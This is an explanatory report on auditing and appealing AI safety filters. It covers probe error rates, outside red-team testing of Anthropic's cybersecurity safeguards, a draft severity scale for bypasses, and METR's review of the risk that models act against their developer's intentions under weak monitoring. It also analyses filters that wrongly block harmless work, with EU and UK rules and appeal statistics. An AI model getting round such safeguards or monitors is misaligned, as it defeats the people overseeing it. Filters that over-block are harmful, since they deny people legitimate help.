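Because harmful requests are rare, an auditor can plant some, like the 1,000 test attacks on the disclosure sheet. The 7% miss rate on those attacks has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points if the attacks are independent. If they are 20 attacks in 50 wordings each, and each attack works either in all its wordings or in none, they amount to only 20 tests and the margin is about 11 points. Adding new kinds of attack therefore improves the estimate much more than rewording old ones.

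The people who run the filter should not be able to recognise an auditor's planted requests, or they could treat them differently. But somebody at the company has to know about the test, or the auditor might be banned or even reported to the police. A small team that has no part in running the filter could keep a list of these requests. The system could also record the filter's decision and then discard the model's answer, so that the test doesn't produce instructions for a weapon.

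### Why audits go out of date

An audit covers one combination of language model, probe, text classifier and threshold. Each new language model needs a new probe, so the old error rates no longer apply. Retraining the probe for the same model can also change which requests it flags, even if the policy hasn't changed.

An audit can become outdated quickly. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within about three weeks of launch and its biology classifier within two months, so an audit completed on launch day would have been out of date for both by then. Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a yearly audit would have missed most of these versions.

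Auditors can reuse some of their work when the operator changes the filter. If only the threshold changes, an auditor who kept the test scores can recalculate the error rates without sending new requests. For other changes, the auditor can rerun the same test set and compare the results item by item. The set has to stay secret, because a probe trained on it would score well on it without improving on anything else. The auditor should also record a digital fingerprint of the audited files, so that anyone with access can later check whether the operator still uses them.

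An audit can also go out of date without any change to the filter, for example if an operator that sold its model to programmers starts selling it to hospitals.

### Outside tests of Anthropic's safeguards

The US government has tested Fable 5's safeguards through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tried both the original cybersecurity safeguards and the ones retrained in June, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account does not give the number of attempts, the success rate or the level of access. This illustrates Casper and colleagues' argument that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The safeguards may also wrongly block many requests, since blocking more is one way to make a filter strong.

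Bug bounty participants and the UK AI Security Institute have also looked for ways past Anthropic's filters. In June, Anthropic started another programme on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws, to collect reports of possible ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would share new safeguards for independent testing.

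Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how much an attacker gains over existing tools;
- how many different tasks the bypass works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily somebody else could discover it.

A scale like this would make reports of missed harm easier to compare, because a trick that produces one routine answer would no longer count the same as one that disables the whole filter. No similar scale exists for wrongful blocks, but one could be based on how many people are affected, what they lose and whether they have an alternative.

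METR has examined Anthropic's safety claims with access to unpublished material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version of the report but left out of the public one led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

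This monitoring is separate from the filter that screens customers' requests. But operators also choose what to publish about their content filters, and an auditor who relies on public material could be misled in the same way.

The terms of a review also affect how far readers can trust it. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during its checks. Anthropic supplied much more unpublished data for a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The terms of that review were also better for readers. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any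 findings depended on the missing material.

None of these outside examinations appears to have measured wrongful blocking. The testers looked for dangerous answers that got through, and METR's two reviews covered the models' own behaviour and their use in AI research. No outsider has yet published an estimate of how many harmless requests Anthropic's filters block, or of which professions and languages they affect most. The same seems to be true of Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes.

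### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires broader audits, but only of services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Under Article 37, such a service has to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company certain other services in the previous 12 months, and the company has to provide access to all relevant data and premises. The audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to report how it has carried them out or explain why it has not.

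The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including the duties to publish error rates for automated moderation (Article 15) and to assess systemic risks, which include harm to freedom of expression. Wrongful blocking is therefore within the auditor's remit, but the auditor may not examine it closely, because it is much easier to confirm that a company has published an error rate than to measure the rate again.

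Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from the same services to study systemic risks and the company's measures against them. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose an alternative. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch is using this route to study whether Google's AI-written summaries divert readers from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask a chatbot's operator for flag rates by language, or for a sample of flagged prompts with personal details removed.

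Researchers without this vetting can use Article 40(12), which covers only publicly accessible data. That is little help with a filter on private conversations.

Vetted access has started slowly. The German regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

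### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in this category before. Fines for breaches can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

The European Commission's official notice, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives the services four months from notification to meet their new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News reports disagree about the date. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land gives the end of December. The first services the Commission designated had to comply from August 2023 and published their audits in November 2024.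 On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around April 2028.

The designation may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives the example of an election. A request for the names of local candidates should now fall under the rules for very large services, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. As of early September, the Commission had not published the full decision, so the exact boundary was unclear.

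The Commission may have chosen the search engine category partly because of liability. Online platforms are generally not liable for illegal content that their users upload, as long as they don't know about it. If the Commission had classified ChatGPT as a platform, OpenAI could have argued that its model's answers were other people's content too.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be included as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess along with those of its search engine. The Commission's notice supports this to some extent, since the Commission claims investigative powers there over the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system". If OpenAI uses the same filter for searches and ordinary chats, an auditor who tests it on searches will also learn something about how it handles chats. But the error rates could differ, because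 people ask a chatbot for things they wouldn't type into a search engine.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published the most about using probes as filters, yet neither Claude nor the Gemini chatbot appears to be a designated service. The operators of both can still invite auditors, but then they choose the auditor and set the terms.

### Ofcom's accuracy criteria

Britain's Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias "proactive technology" is before recommending it in a code of practice. Ofcom uses the term for tools that look for harmful content without waiting for a user's report, which would presumably include a probe that screened posts.

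Ofcom proposed its criteria in June 2025, in the consultation that became *Online Safety* (2025). In the draft, Ofcom asked providers to test a tool with suitable measures, balance precision against recall, and have people review some of what the tool detects. Ofcom set no minimum score, so a provider that could justify its balance between precision and recall could meet the criteria with a filter that makes many mistakes.

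The criteria are not yet in force. On 16 November 2026 the minister responsible for online safety laid a new code on proactive technologies before Parliament, along with amendments to four existing codes. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) says that Ofcom recommends using such technology to find previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Parliament has 40 days, not counting longer recesses, to reject the new code, so it can't take effect before 2027. The code applies to services where users share content with each other, so it probably wouldn't cover a filter on private conversations with a chatbot.

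A separate British scheme would set numerical standards for accuracy. Ofcom will be able to order a service to use an accredited tool against terrorism or child abuse content, but only after ministers approve minimum standards and somebody accredits tools that meet them. Ofcom gave the government its final advice on these standards in May 2026. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom preferred audit-based accreditation and rejected mandatory independent testing. Audits cost less if they rely on the developer's own evidence, but that evidence can have the same gaps as the tool. If a developer never tested its classifier on Welsh, an auditor who only reads the test results can point out the omission but can't say how many harmless Welsh messages the classifier would flag.

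## Appeals and the correction of errors

An audit estimates how many of a filter's decisions are wrong. In an appeal, a user asks the operator to review one decision, which is often the user's only way to get it changed. Appeals can also reveal mistakes that the operator's own tests missed, because users write messages that nobody at the company thought to test.

### From notice to decision

Suppose a filter blocks a biologist's question because of an attached file. The notice names the file and the category, "growing or modifying dangerous pathogens". The biologist fills in a form, explains that the file describes a harmless laboratory strain, and asks for a review.

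The appeal form matters because it can include facts the filter lacked, such as a security tester's contract with a network's owner. An attacker can also claim to have such a contract, so the reviewer needs some way to check.

The reviewer should see the blocked message, the conversation before it, any files or search results the model read, the rule in question and the user's explanation. The filter's score should stay hidden, at least until the reviewer has decided, because it is not independent evidence of whether the filter was right.

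A score of 0.97 is also easy to misread as a 97% chance that the message is harmful. If half of the probe's training examples were harmful but only one live message in 100,000 is, the chance is about 1 in 3,000, by the same calculation as for the score of 0.79 earlier. Running the filter again doesn't help either, since the same text produces the same activations and score.

A reviewer reverses the block if the message breaks no rule. Safety margins complicate appeals because the policy then requires blocking some messages that everyone agrees are harmless. A reviewer who applies that policy correctly has to uphold those blocks, unless the reviewer has the power to make exceptions.

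The remedy should undo whatever the flag did. After a wrongful ban, the operator restores the account and deletes the flag from its record so that it doesn't count towards another ban. After a wrongful block, the operator has to let the message through when the user sends it again. Otherwise the same filter will block it again, even though the user won the appeal. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so a refund may be due as well.

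### When the message no longer exists

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. If an operator deletes flagged messages on that schedule, a user who appeals on day 40 is too late for anyone to review the message. The operator may still have the probe's score, which the user disputes, but can't check it against the deleted text.

If flagged messages are deleted before a late appeal arrives, the operator can't fairly uphold every restriction, because some people learned of theirs late. But if it lifts them all, an attacker can win by waiting a month. An operator can avoid this by keeping flagged messages until the deadline for appeals has passed, and by pausing deletion while an appeal is open. Keeping the messages reduces privacy somewhat, which the operator can limit by giving only reviewers access to them.

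Another solution is to delete the text but keep a digital fingerprint of it. If the user supplies a copy of the message, a matching fingerprint shows that the copy is unaltered. This works only for users who still have a copy. Anthropic lets banned users log in and export their data, but it may restrict the export depending on which rule they broke.

### Retraining on corrected cases

A reversed block gives the developer a hard negative, a harmless message that the probe mistook for a harmful one. Its training error is large, 0.97 in this case, but it is one example among perhaps a million, so adding it alone would hardly change the weights. The developer has to find or write many similar messages, here other descriptions of harmless strains. If the labelling procedure also labels the message harmful, the developer has to correct the procedure first, or it will mislabel the new examples too.

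Retraining only on successful appeals would make the filter worse at catching attacks. Users appeal wrongful blocks but don't report their own harmful requests that got through, so each round of retraining would add only harmless examples and push scores down. The developer therefore needs to add newly discovered attacks at the same time and set the threshold again afterwards. Attackers may also file appeals to trick reviewers into labeling disguised attacks as harmless.

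Some corrected cases are more useful as a test set than as training data, because the developer can use them to check after each retraining whether old mistakes have come back.

An operator may also need permission to reuse the messages. Anthropic promised not to train models on the traffic it keeps for 30 days, and a probe is arguably a model. A consent box on the appeal form would resolve this. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have disclosed whether it retrains its probes on successful appeals, although Anthropic narrowed its biology filter after complaints.

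### Anthropic's figures for banned accounts

A user can contest a ban by logging in to Claude.ai with the banned account and submitting a form to Anthropic's Safeguards team. Anthropic publishes the results every six months. The table compares the first half of 2026 with the second half of 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
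|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold, so the overturn rate tripled. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, so the rise can't be explained by users becoming more willing to appeal in general. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient. Some of the 2026 reversals may also be of bans from 2025.

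Neither overturn rate is a false positive rate. Suppose an operator has a million harmless accounts and bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them by mistake. Thirty of the wrongly banned users appeal, as do 20 of the rightly banned users, and reviewers reverse 20 of the mistaken bans. The overturn rate is 40%, although only 10% of the bans were wrong and the false positive rate is 0.01%. If all 100 wrongly banned users had moved to another chatbot instead of appealing, the overturn rate would have been zero with the same number of mistaken bans.

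The owners of more than 96% of the accounts that Anthropic banned in either period did not appeal. Many probably knew why they had lost access, but others may have given up or never seen the appeal form. If reviewers reversed only mistaken bans, the 42,000 reversals mean that at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong, and the true share could be much higher.

The bans also have many causes, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, and the totals don't show how many began with a classifier's flag, let alone a probe's. They also leave out blocked messages, so they don't count a chemist whose questions the filter blocks every day but who keeps the account.

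### Contesting a single block

Anthropic offers less formal routes for a single blocked request: a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API customers. The first two take seconds, which suits a small loss. But they are closer to bug reports than appeals, because a later improvement to the filter does not help a user who needs an answer now. Only the form resembles an individual review. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it receives this way, how quickly it responds or how often it agrees.

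Users can contest a warning by email, and an organisation whose access Anthropic has paused can request a review from the login screen. For API customers, Anthropic links warnings to the level of violations across the whole account, so false flags on one employee's work could count against the company's other employees.

None of these routes is much help to someone whose ordinary work falls inside the safety margin. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses, might have to appeal several times a day and explain the same contract each time. Checking the tester's permission once, in advance, makes more sense.

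### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards for approved users. An earlier version, which Anthropic described as free, had a single level of access for its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced it in October.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
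|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

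The new tiers cover recent Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos, which launched in June as the same model as Fable but with fewer safeguards. Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

Verification establishes who is asking and with what authority, which a probe cannot detect from a request. It does not make the classifiers more accurate, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work that their tier allows. The exemption covers only cybersecurity, so an approved tester who asks about a toxin faces the same biology filter as everyone else.

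An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic, rather than an outside reviewer, considers the new application. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Who can't get verified, and what it costs

People on the free plan cannot join the program. Individuals can get only Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester with no registered organisation cannot get the tier meant for that work. A small testing firm can qualify without an industry accreditation or similar proof, but it must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A firm that wants to use its access on work for customers needs separate approval for each service.

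Better paperwork can't help some applicants. In an earlier October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic said it considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates, including the risk that somebody could compel access. It also takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they could lead Anthropic to exclude a team defending a hospital in a country whose government it distrusts. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government, which a foreign power grid operator may not want.

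Those who qualify give up some privacy. Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires an organisation to attest that it runs background checks. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, though some organisations are exempt, and people may review conversations that the automated systems flag. Anthropic can therefore link a named person to the security questions they ask. Those conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a leak could help attackers.

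Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can take part without having data from internal work retained. Neither option helps independent researchers much.

These demands are easier to justify for someone who wants help writing exploits than for someone who wants to find out what a suspicious file does. The second person may accept a blocked answer rather than meet the demands. Exempting professionals may also reduce the pressure to narrow the filter for everyone else, because the customers with the strongest complaints encounter it less often.

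### Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to appeal moderation decisions. Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after telling a user about a decision. Users can challenge content removals and restrictions, account suspensions, and decisions to leave up content that a user reported. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform has to reverse its decision without undue delay.

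Under the Digital Services Act, qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, and platforms may not leave them to automated systems alone. A post on Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, argues that the word "supervision" may allow staff to oversee the process without examining every complaint. On that reading, a platform could use a second classifier to decide most appeals while employees check samples. This would be quick and could still correct many errors, but a user with an unusual case might never reach a person. In January 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it enforces the rule (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

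Article 21 adds an independent review. Users can choose any certified body that handles their type of dispute, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Both sides have to engage in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind them, and the user can still go to court.

Both articles apply only to online platforms, which the Act defines as hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Micro and small companies are generally exempt. A private conversation with a chatbot does not reach the public, so if a filter blocks a user's prompt, the user probably has no right to complain under Article 20.

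Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because users can create their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. If they are right, users could complain under Article 20 when OpenAI removes a custom GPT they have published, but probably still not when it blocks a private question. It is less clear whether they could complain about losing a whole account over private messages, because the ban also cuts off the public features.

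ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine does not settle whether its users have a right to complain, because Articles 20 and 21 belong to the Act's separate section on online platforms. Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that search engines are hosting services. That would support a duty to send statements of reasons under Article 17, but would not by itself create a right to complain.

Anthropic says its reports include "complaint-handling mechanisms", so it evidently has a complaint system for the Claude.ai features it considers covered by the Act. A user not covered by Article 20 of the Act may still have a right to human review of a fully automated ban under the General Data Protection Regulation, but would rarely have that right for a single blocked prompt.

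### Results on social media

Figures from social networks are the best available guide to how such rights work in practice. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and platforms reversed about 30% of them. That rate is nearly three times Anthropic's latest overturn rate, but Anthropic's covers only bans, and most of the decisions Pingen counts were probably about posts.

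Far fewer disputes reach an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content and judges it against the platform's own policies, which it can do without a classifier's score. The table shows its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, taken from its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Against the platform, after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
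| For the platform, after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Against the platform by default, without the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Including default decisions raises the rate to 88%, but those show only that the platform failed to supply the evidence. The 59% covers both wrongful removals and harmful posts that platforms left up. The rate was 52% for removed content alone and 35% for suspended accounts, the latter based on fewer than 150 cases. Decisions took 65 days on average, which is far too slow for someone who needs an answer from a chatbot but could still help someone who has been banned.

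The latest figures, in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), are higher, with 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and a disagreement rate of 74% where reviewers could see the content. The increase does not necessarily mean that platforms got worse, because the Centre had started to accept disputes about fraud. These became its largest category of eligible disputes, and in the earlier report it had disagreed with 80% of the decisions to leave suspected scams online. Missing evidence remained a problem, and Google provided only two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested.

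User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a rate of 72.1% for cases where the body made a substantive legal assessment. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. The body received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. As with Anthropic's appeals, these percentages don't measure the error rate of moderation in general, because people choose which decisions to dispute.

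Winning a dispute does not guarantee a remedy. By the body's own count, TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' recommendations in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could also use the decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems, but a platform that ignores a ruling on one post seems unlikely to adjust its filter in response to that ruling.

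How these bodies are funded is also disputed. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven certified bodies, all of them free for users, and platforms pay regardless of who wins. They argue that this rewards bodies for handling many cases rather than handling them well. The argument partly reflects the platforms' interests, since the partnership behind it runs a working group of online platforms.

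A laboratory experiment from 2018 and 2019, which helped inspire Article 21, found that external review made providers' decisions more accurate. But complainants in the experiment paid a substantial fee, refunded if they won, and the provider had to obey the ruling. The final law made rulings non-binding and allowed only a nominal fee for users, which no dispute body now charges. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the present system. A refundable fee might discourage hopeless complaints about bans, but hardly anyone would pay €10 to contest one blocked question.
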